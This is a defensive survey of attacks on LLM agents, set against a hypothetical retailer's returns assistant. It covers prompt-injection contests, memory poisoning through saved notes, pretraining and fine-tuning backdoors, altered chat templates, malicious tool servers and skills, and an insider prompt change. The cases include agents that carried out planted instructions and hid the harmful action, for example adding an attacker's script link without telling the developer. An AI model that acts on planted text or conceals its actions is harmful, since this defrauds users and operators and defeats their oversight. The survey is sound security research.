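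The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Attempts succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as email and shopping services (4.8 percent) than against coding agents (2.5 percent). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding tasks may have looked more like the examples in the models' safety training.

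The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who defeats a strong model can therefore reuse the attack widely, but attacks developed on a weak model may be of little use against the strongest.

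Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text, because contestants could read the conversation before they wrote and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Contestants did have that advantage, but the rates also average in beginners' failures. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably do better than the average.

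In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used a model instead of people as the attacker. The attacking model proposed several texts to plant, a second model scored the agent's response to each, and the attacking model refined the best ones. The agents worked in AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging services. The researchers paired each of five ordinary tasks with each of four harmful ones in every service, for a total of 80 pairs across the four services. A program checked whether the harmful action had happened.

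The researchers' best method succeeded in 45.2 percent of trials against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4.7 percent against GPT-5. It wrote one text to work across many tasks, as outside authors usually must because they can't see what the user will ask. Over four runs, it succeeded against GPT-5 at least once in 30 percent of the pairs. But it never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel service, which the researchers had left out when they developed the text.

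The attacker's skill made a large difference. When GPT-5-mini wrote the texts instead of GPT-5, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7 to 0.4 percent. Claims of authority often worked on Qwen on the first try, but GPT-5 tended to ignore them and continue with the user's task. The texts that did mislead GPT-5 presented the harmful action as part of that task. In some runs, safety training also hindered the attacking model, which wrote planted texts that warned the agent not to trust them.

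Both experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its competition several times up to August 2026. It has also started a three-week bug bounty that pays people for finding ways to inject instructions into agents as companies actually deploy them. The bounty will match the retailer's situation more closely than a test of the model alone would, because the code around an agent can block an action that the model has accepted.

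### Why the rates cannot be compared

The retrieval tests plant texts in a store and measure whether they reach the model and change its answer. The competition started at a later stage, with the text already in the agent's context, so the text did not have to be retrieved first.

| Test | Where it starts | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, PoisonedRAG | Five texts per question in the store | The model gives the false answer | 97% of questions |
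| Nie and colleagues, PoisonedRAG with reranking | Planted texts in the store | The model gives the false answer | 13.3% of questions |
| Dahal and Xiong, one planted text | One text per question in the store | The answer contains the false claim, or endorses it | 60% or 35% of questions |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | Text already in the context | A harmful action, usually one that the reply conceals | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
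| Hofer and colleagues, GPT-5 | Text in material that the agent may open | A harmful action | 4.7% of trials, or 30% of task pairs |

The two rates from Dahal and Xiong describe the same 100 answers. A search for the attacker's words found them in 60, but a language model judged that only 35 endorsed the false claim. With TrustRAG, the best defence in the test, the search still found 60, while the judge's count fell to 11. Many of the defended answers mentioned the claim to reject it. Someone who relied on the word search would wrongly conclude that the defence had no effect.

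The success rate depends just as much on the choice of denominator. Contestants could try a text many times before they submitted it for judging. Their 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions. The 20.0 percent rate that Schneier quoted for GPT-5.6 Sol is a different measure, because it covers up to 15 attempts.

Two tests of the same model can also use different settings. GPT-5 ran without extended reasoning in the competition and with a medium amount in AgentDojo. The retailer can use any one of these tests to compare models if they all ran under the same conditions. To estimate its own risk, the retailer would have to test the returns assistant itself, with the assistant's own tools, retrieval and refund limits.

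### What people have planted on the open web

Success rates don't measure how often people attempt prompt injection, so Google looked for attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion web pages. The researchers searched for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", had Gemini judge whether each match seemed out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

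Many of the real prompt injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted better summaries of their pages, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. One tried to keep AI agents away by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to make the assistant delete the files on its user's computer. Google judged these unlikely to work and found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

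The number of malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals with that figure, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

Forcepoint, a security company, found similar material on the web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. These findings are compatible because people can share a tool without coordinating a campaign. Google also found text that appeared to have been generated by an automated marketing tool.

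The lack of sophisticated attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. A search for well-known phrases finds crude attacks most easily, and it would have missed the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and any page behind a login. Google's last snapshot was from February 2026, before many of the current agents were available, and the company expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Anyone targeting the returns assistant would also have little reason to use a public web page. They would put the text in an email, a product name or a delivery note, which a web scan doesn't cover.

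## How can a memory entry make one input act later?

The text of a tracking page normally disappears from the context when the session ends. But if the model first saves a note about the page, the code can load that note into a session weeks later, with no further action by the page's author. Researchers call planting false or malicious notes "memory poisoning".

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into a store, a write function that turns the context into new entries, and a retrieval function that picks entries for a new query. For a planted note to act later, the write function has to turn it into an entry, the store has to keep that entry, and the retrieval function has to pick it.

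### What triggers a write, and who chooses the words

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The table shows how each one works and which weaknesses it exposes.

| Channel | What triggers the write | What decides the wording | Type of write | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to save something | The instruction | Direct | The model can't reliably tell instructions from data |
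| Standing rule in the system prompt | Any content that seems to fit the rule | The model's judgement | Inferred | The rule is vague, and the model loses track of who wrote what |
| Compaction | The context reaches a size limit, or the session ends | The summarising prompt and the model | Inferred | The prompt doesn't separate trusted from untrusted text, and a long input can trigger the write |
| Experience to procedure | The agent completes a task, recovers from an error or receives a correction | The model's judgement | Inferred | Nothing checks a new procedure, and later revisions build on a bad step |

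The first three channels share two other weaknesses: all sources are mixed in one context, and nothing checks an entry between deciding to save it and saving it.

In a "direct" write, the assistant stores content specified by an instruction. An outsider's email can cause a direct write even though it reaches the assistant indirectly, because the term doesn't describe the attacker's route. A filter may recognise the command that a direct write needs, whereas an inferred write needs only text that seems worth keeping.

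The returns assistant uses compaction, which means its code asks the model to condense each chat when it ends. An attacker can exploit this by repeating a claim in different words, since the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance.

### What the store holds and how entries return

An agent may save a summary, a list of extracted facts, the steps of a successful task or the original text. According to Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, agents also tag each entry and link it to related ones. For the map, it helps to separate four kinds of memory:

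- **Conversation history** is a transcript or summary of earlier sessions.
- **Saved preferences** are short statements about a user, such as "prefers email to phone".
- **Task records** describe what the agent did and how it turned out. The agent may copy them as examples or turn them into procedures.
- **Shared stores** hold any of these for several users, so one person's entry can affect another person's session.

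*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing memory entries for a new session. The code can search for entries similar to the user's question, use a second model to select relevant ones, or load everything. The returns assistant loads every note in the customer's file, so a false note there is certain to reach the model.

### Three conditions and four studies

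Dash and colleagues give three conditions for a successful attack:

1. The agent writes to memory during an ordinary task.
2. The entry says what the attacker wants it to say.
3. A later session retrieves the entry, and the agent acts on it without further help from the attacker.

Four studies from 2026 test these conditions with different attackers.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests an existing attack called MINJA on an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. The agent stores past questions with their solutions and reuses similar ones as examples. The attacker, a regular user, asks about patient A and adds that A's data has moved to patient B's record. The attacker then repeats the question with a shorter version of the claim, which leaves a brief, plausible entry in memory.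 When a colleague later asks an ordinary question about A, the agent may look up B's record instead.

Pulipaka and colleagues studied "sleeper" memories, which an outside author can plant through a document. A user gives the assistant the document, and hidden text in it causes the assistant to save a false memory about the user. The researchers used a language model to refine one text that works with many documents and false memories. When a later question was related to the false memory, a second model selected that memory at least 90 percent of the time. For unrelated questions, the rate was 3 to 18 percent.

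In *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an attacker used ordinary conversation to store a preference in an agent's memory, such as always using a certain tool. Each tool had a safe and a risky version. The stored preference made agents choose the risky version in almost every later task, and often made them carry out steps in an unsafe order. This never happened with a harmless preference or with none. The default system prompt told agents to give stored preferences priority, but removing that instruction lowered the rate only to 94.4 percent for two of the models.

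Dash and colleagues tested six kinds of attack by an outsider in 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES was easier to poison. It saves memories more freely and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool.

| Study | Attacker | Share of attacks that stored the entry | Later effect |
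|---|---|---|---|
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | Regular user of a shared agent | 100% with an empty store | 53% to 62% of attacks gave the wrong patient's data |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, goals that involve actions | Author of a document | 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97% (GPT-5.4) when the model manages its own memory | 60% to 89% of related tasks, once the entry is in the context |
| Xu and colleagues | Someone who can converse with the agent | 97% to 100% on one tool framework | 97% to 100% of tasks used the risky tool |
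| Dash and colleagues | Author of outside content | 34% (OpenClaw), 67% (HERMES) | 17% (OpenClaw), 65% (HERMES), once stored |

The last column mixes two kinds of rate, because Pulipaka and colleagues and Dash and colleagues both count only attacks that had already passed an earlier stage. Multiplying the two rates that Dash and colleagues report for each kind of attack, then averaging the results, gives about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for HERMES. Pulipaka and colleagues report combined rates of 3 to 66 percent for related tasks that involve actions when a separate model manages memory.

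The studies also differ in realism. Dash and colleagues often gave the agent the hostile text in a labelled block instead of having it fetch an email or web page. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a selection of their successful attacks on public websites, and 24 of 25 worked on both ChatGPT and Claude. This confirms that the route exists in real products, but it doesn't show how often a new attack would succeed, because the attacks they picked had already worked.

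Torres and colleagues ran the test closest to the retailer's mailbox, with an attacker who only sends email. In one example, an email falsely says that a coworker has a new address, and the agent later sends the user's message to that address. Agents stored about 98 percent of such planted texts, and about 60 percent later took effect.

### How much a full store helps

A store with many genuine entries might crowd out a false one. The evidence is mixed.

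Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues added six genuine entries to the agent's memory, two of them about patient A. The attack's success rate fell from 62 to 6.7 percent on GPT-4o-mini and from 53 percent to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. The agent retrieved the three past questions with the closest spelling to the new one. Genuine questions about patient A matched more closely than the attacker's, which also contained patient B's number.

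When the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38 percent on GPT-4o-mini and 27 percent on Llama. By then the attacker had made four attempts, so ten entries may have been the entire store. The researchers expect that millions of hospital records would make the attack much harder, but they tested only one pair of patients.

Xu and colleagues found that harmless entries gave far less protection. With 100 harmless entries and one malicious one in memory, agents still chose the risky tool in 91.7 to 100 percent of tasks.

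In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed a hostile text in one tool result and tracked its effects across a series of later tasks. They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, first with an empty store and then after loading about 50 earlier conversations. Loading the conversations reduced the effect in all five. In Memora, the text still caused the attacker's chosen behaviour at least once in 45 percent of task series, but in only 5 percent of individual tasks. In Letta, it no longer had any effect.

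The systems stored the hostile text almost as often as before but retrieved it less often. This suggests that genuine entries can crowd out a false one when they compete for a few retrieval places. The hospital agent's memory held genuine questions about the same patient, but a rule about which tool to use may have no similar entries to compete with it. Crowding doesn't protect the returns assistant, because it loads a customer's whole file.

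### A note from March and a refund in May

On 4 March, a customer asks the returns assistant about a late lamp and forwards a message from the marketplace seller. In it, the seller falsely claims that she has agreed to accept a 50% refund on any return. The assistant answers her question about delivery. When the chat ends, the model summarizes it and saves "customer accepts 50% refunds from this seller" to memory.

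She uses the assistant again in April for an unrelated order. The code loads the note, but it has no effect.

On 20 May she returns the lamp undamaged. The retailer promises a full refund, but the note seems to record an exception she accepted, so the model requests a refund of half the price. The refund code rejects refunds above the order price, so it lets this one through.

Someone who investigates the May session will find only the assistant's own note, with no text from the seller. To trace the error, the retailer needs a record for the note itself:

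| What to record | The March note |
|---|---|
| Original writer | The seller, in a message that the customer forwarded |
| Who chose the wording | The model, when it condensed the chat |
| Date and session | 4 March, the chat about the late lamp |
| Source | A saved copy of the forwarded message |
| Sessions that can read it | All her later chats, staff sessions that open her file, and sessions of any account merged with hers |
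| Sessions that have read it | The April and May chats |
| Entries derived from it | Any note that the model saved after reading it |

The last row matters because the May session may save its own note, such as "half refund paid as agreed". Yang and colleagues call this propagation, distinguish it from the persistence of the original entry, and found both in all five memory systems. If staff delete only the March note, the May note can cause the same mistake again.

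Correcting the assistant in conversation may not help either. Xu and colleagues corrected agents that had chosen the wrong tool, but the agents went back to that tool in every trial. Staff therefore have to find and delete the entries, which requires a record of where each one came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system that records each entry's writer, channel, trust score and history of changes, so an operator can isolate everything that one agent wrote.

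### Provenance labels

Filters that look for instructions often miss attacks that don't look like instructions, whether these arrive through memory, emails or web pages. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors, and the best caught 84 percent of attacks that contained recognisable instructions but only 43 percent of those that looked like ordinary information. Pulipaka and colleagues used an optimised system prompt to cut the rate of false memories in Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2 percent, but it rose to 64.6 percent when the attacker adapted to the prompt.

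A provenance label records where an entry came from, so the code can give it less weight without judging whether it is true. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured this in Aegis, a memory product from the author's own company. Aegis ranks entries by a weighted sum, which in simplified form is

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. A trusted entry therefore ranks above an untrusted one as long as the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is smaller than

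0.7 × w_t / w_s

With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin is 0.175. Karunanidhi planted 360 false statements, 1.2 percent of the store, worded to resemble the expected questions. The wording gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32, well above the margin, so the label had almost no effect. Accuracy fell from 85 percent to 30 percent without the label and to 31.7 percent with it. The product's content filter rejected none of the 360 statements.

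Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the margin to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5 percent. But the new weights cut accuracy from 85.8 to 4.2 percent in a separate test that had no false statements and whose correct answers came from untrusted sources. With these weights, the retailer would lose accurate notes from carriers' pages along with false ones. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the context untrusted entries can fill, but has not tested this.

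Source labels also fail if the system drops them when text passes from one component to another. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a defence based on source labels stopped every attack until the attacker sent the same text through a trusted tool. The attack then always succeeded, unless the system kept the original untrusted label on the text. Even with that label kept, the defence wrongly discounted true corrections from untrusted sources.

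The March note has this problem because the model rewrote the seller's claim. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs each entry to prove which user, agent or tool wrote it, but a signature on the March note would show only that the assistant wrote it. *MemLineage* therefore also records which earlier entries influenced each new one, and blocks sensitive actions that rely on any entry traceable to an untrusted one. With this rule, the refund code could hold the May payment for staff to check.

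MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack in a simulation that used scripted behaviour instead of a live model, and it added less than a millisecond per operation. The main difficulty in a live system is estimating how strongly one entry influenced another. In the paper's tests, the estimated influence fell with each rewrite, so a cut-off that caught an attack after one rewrite could miss it after five. A lower cut-off catches longer chains but will probably also block more legitimate notes.

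### Separate stores

Another option is to store the operator's rules separately from users' preferences. Xu and colleagues tested this alone, and then with an instruction that the operator's rules always take priority. The table shows how often agents still chose the risky tool.

| Framework and model | One store | Separate stores | Separate stores and priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
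| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from the priority rule, and the size of the improvement varied widely because the model still had to follow that rule. When the defence failed, the agent had usually retrieved both the rule and the preference but treated a strongly worded preference as a rule. The retailer can avoid relying on the model by having the refund code read the refund percentage from the policy database.

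The retailer already files each customer's notes separately, but that doesn't help with the March note because it is in the customer's own file. In systems that learn from everyone, separating users also keeps one person's solved question from helping another. The hospital agent shared its memory among staff for this reason.

### Expiry

If the retailer deleted notes after 60 days, the March note would be gone by 20 May, but the retailer would also lose an accurate March note about a fault in a kettle still under guarantee. The seller could also send the claim again.

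Some systems reduce an entry's weight gradually instead. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a Weibull decay function, which in its usual form is

w = exp(−(t / η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the system last retrieved the entry, η sets the speed of the decay and κ sets its shape. With η at 60 days and κ at 1, a note last retrieved 77 days ago has a weight of 0.28. If a session retrieved it on 10 May, its weight on 20 May is 0.85. An assistant that loads every note in each session would reset t to zero each time, so the retailer should measure t from the date the note was written.

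An attacker can also write an entry so that the system keeps it. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that still worked after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, even when the system consolidated, updated or forgot entries. One method was to make the entry look important.

*Forget to Improve* (2026) tested an agent with limited memory that discards its least useful entries. When the agent scored entries by usefulness alone, poisoning succeeded about 80 percent of the time, which was no better than keeping every entry. Adding each entry's origin to the score reduced the success rate to zero, but it rose to as much as 30 percent when the attacker could forge the origin.

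## What can suppliers and insiders change?

Customers, sellers and carriers influence the returns assistant by giving it something to read. A supplier or an insider can change the assistant itself, including the weights used to compute its answers, the code that assembles its context and the instructions that define its job. They often do this before any customer uses it. A filter on customers' messages and carriers' pages may then find nothing wrong, because the messages and pages are legitimate.

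Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the weights and the system prompt in the trusted core. The table lists what suppliers can change, in the order the system is built.

| Component | How a change works | Access needed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns a false belief or a hidden response | Publishing text where a crawler collects it | As long as the model is in use, unless later training removes it |
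| Base weights | Altered numbers produce altered behaviour | Control of the file, or of a site that offers it | Until the operator replaces the file |
| Fine-tuning data and adapters | A few examples teach an exception | Writing examples, or training the adapter | Until someone retrains without the bad examples |
| Prompt template | Code adds hidden instructions to the context | An account on a model-sharing site | Until the operator replaces the template |
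| Software package | Code runs with the assistant's own rights | Control of the package or its maintainer's account | Until removal, plus any damage already done |
| Tool server | Its descriptions and results enter the context | Control of the server | As long as the assistant stays connected |
| Agent skill | The agent follows the skill's instructions as part of its job | An account on a skills marketplace | Until someone uninstalls it |
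| Model update | A different model answers under the same name | The supplier's right to release models | Until the next update |

### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Developers first train a language model on text from the public web, a stage called pretraining. Anyone who publishes on the web may therefore contribute training text. An attacker can publish text that plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

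Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of how much text the model was trained on. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (a model's weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

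The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models in total. Each planted document had up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

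They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are unlikely:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each token given the text before it. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The number of documents mattered much more than their share of the training text, since 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

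Anthropic says the researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it immediately after pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, are hard to measure until the model has had further training for the task. The result is also limited, because a backdoor that produces gibberish could stop the returns assistant from answering but couldn't make it pay a refund. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

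### Getting planted text into the training data

Writing 250 documents is easy. According to Anthropic, the harder part for an attacker is getting them into a developer's dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

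In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive, the chance that an attempt to comment on a random page would put a comment in the final dataset was 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 comments in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 random pages. But most pages have no comments section, and the attacker can skip those. On the pages that have one, the chance is about 4 percent, so roughly 6,300 successful posts would be enough.

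That figure is probably too low. The researchers replaced comments in saved copies of pages instead of posting on live sites, where logins and spam controls would stop some attempts. They also tested only one developer's filters. And 250 comments contain much less text than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents, because the comments averaged under 40 words and the documents 1,680 tokens.

Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two thirds of planted claims that one company was better than another. A false but readable claim is therefore more likely to reach the model than an obvious anomaly.

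### Does the effect survive later training?

Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. When the comments made up 0.1 percent of the training text, a 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning reduced that gap to 2.6 points. For the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the gap fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. Larger models seemed to lose more of the effect.

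Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were planted, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

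They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which an employee of that company might type in an ordinary request. The table shows how often the finished agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries.

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
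|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single try would succeed less often. The researchers counted 32 tries because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

These results come from documents that stated the link as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent were much less effective, at 3.2 percent for the largest model and the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief. Prose is also harder to filter out, which makes these results worse for defenders.

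The trends in the two studies may differ because a preference between companies can affect many ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor depends on a trigger that clean training data may never contain. Both studies used models much smaller than those in current products, so neither trend reliably predicts what a large model would do.

Hu and colleagues' strongest result also took far more than 250 documents. It used 0.1 percent of the text, or about 500,000 documents, based on their figure of 2,500 documents for 0.0005 percent. When they used only 2,500 documents with the rare string, the largest model produced the command for 1.4 percent of prompts, versus 20 percent in a matching run at the full rate. Each result comes from one training run, and they did not try the file-path trigger with so few documents. The 250-document figure therefore applies to making a model produce gibberish and can't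 be carried over to harmful actions.

The returns assistant is a harder target for this kind of attack than a coding agent, including the retailer's own. The download command works on many computers, but a stranger who writes web pages doesn't know what the retailer calls its refund tool. The stranger could still plant a false belief without knowing that name. For example, a claim that a certain kettle often arrives broken could make the assistant too willing to refund it.

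### Weights, fine-tuning data and adapters

Someone who controls the weights can train the behaviour into a model directly and offer the file for download, without relying on a crawler to find their text.

Fine-tuning data is a smaller target than the web. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the training set had 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Altering 90 of these refusals (2 percent) made the attack succeed more than 90 percent of the time with the trigger and almost never without it.

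One person could write 90 examples. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, and that an attacker might infiltrate those contractors. They add that how feasible this is has been studied less than how feasible web poisoning is.

If the retailer buys examples to train its refund adapter, the contractor who writes them belongs in the inventory. Removing a bad adapter removes its effect because the base weights are unchanged, but training a new adapter on the same examples brings the problem back.

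### Prompt templates that come with a model

A model takes a conversation in a particular format, with markers that show who wrote each part. A short program called a chat template puts the conversation into that format on every call. People who download a model usually get the template in the same file and have little reason to read it.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that changing the template is enough to plant a backdoor. If T is the original template, m is the conversation and π is a hidden instruction, the altered template produces

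T′(m) = π + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and T(m) otherwise

The hidden instruction comes before the operator's system prompt, and models are trained to give text in that position the most authority. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and does not alter the weights.

The researchers tested 18 models. With the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent, while answers without it did not measurably change. They also tested three models as agents in AgentDojo's simulated services. The attack succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases for Mistral-8B, 68.9 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2 percent for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often ran out of tokens while reasoning or considered only the user's task, so its lower rate is not evidence of better judgement.

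Defences against prompt injection did little because they examine text from users and tools. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83 to 36.2 percent, but left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

In a demonstration with OpenHands, a coding agent, the trigger was the phrase "make it production ready". A natural phrase makes a good trigger because the victim supplies it. Five trials without the phrase produced clean web applications. When the phrase was included, the agent did the work but also added a link to the attacker's script, and did not mention the link in its explanation to the developer. The script then ran whenever someone opened the application.

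This route is open to almost anyone. Model developers typically publish full-size weights, and volunteers convert them into the compressed files that people run on their own machines. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and later removed them. They published a screenshot showing that the security scan of one file had finished without a warning. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and an altered template contains neither.

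The returns assistant's model runs on its supplier's servers, so the supplier controls the template. If the retailer switched to a downloaded model, it would have to add the template to its inventory. It could then compare the file with the version the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they warn that many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. The retailer could reduce false alarms by comparing each new file with the last version its own engineers approved.

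### Packages, tool servers and skills

A malicious software package runs with the assistant's own rights, so it can read the credentials for the payment service and use them directly, without manipulating the model. Legitimate packages can also contain flaws that let an outsider do the same. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite research that found 19 flaws in 11 agent frameworks that could let an attacker run code. Removing the package ends its access but doesn't undo the damage, so the retailer also has to replace every credential the package could read.

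Tool servers are harder to inspect because their code runs on someone else's computer. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to models. The server supplies the tool descriptions that go into the model's context, so a malicious description can influence a refund even if the model never calls that tool. The server's owner can also change the description or the tool's code after the retailer has approved both.

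*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a change. A developer connects Google's Gemini CLI to a security scanner on an attacker's server. The scanner returns useful warnings until the developer trusts it, then returns an instruction to read a secret file and send its contents away. Gemini CLI detected and ignored a crude version of this instruction. The researchers' testing program therefore rewrites such instructions until they look like a necessary step in the user's task. It uses the agent's tool calls to choose which wordings to develop further. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4.1, the program was 33 percent more effective at finding weaknesses than a baseline that didn't use the tool calls.

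A skill is a set of instructions, often with some code, that an agent follows to do a particular job. Users install skills from marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves the personal assistant OpenClaw. An attacker who puts an instruction in a web page has to overcome the model's resistance to following outside text, but a skill is supposed to contain instructions, and the user chose to install it.

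Zhang and colleagues started with ten malicious skills and searched for versions that OpenClaw would obey. They found one for each of the ten skills when the agent ran on Kimi-K2.5 and for nine when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Because the search could keep trying new versions, these results show that a working version usually existed. They don't measure how often a typical malicious skill would succeed. Approving a skill after a single test is still risky, because a slightly different version may behave differently.

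### Updates that nobody announces

The supplier of a hosted model can replace it without changing the name the retailer's code uses. Even if the supplier means well and the new model is better on average, the retailer's test results are for the old one. In Litvak's phishing study, for example, some models blocked far more legitimate email than others with the same repaired prompt.

If the supplier offers dated versions of the model, the retailer can specify one in its code and test the next before switching. If not, the retailer can run a fixed set of test conversations every day and look for changes in the refunds the model requests. In either case, the retailer can also save a copy of every tool description and stop using any tool whose description changes. None of these measures would reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the tests. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models performed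 as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and without the trigger they produced the harmful command in at most 0.06 percent of outputs.

### What an insider can change

Insiders need no technical trick, because their jobs give them access to the settings. For example, in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to give users of the social network X answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a post that Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reproduces in part, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's response bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. In the same statement, quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic".

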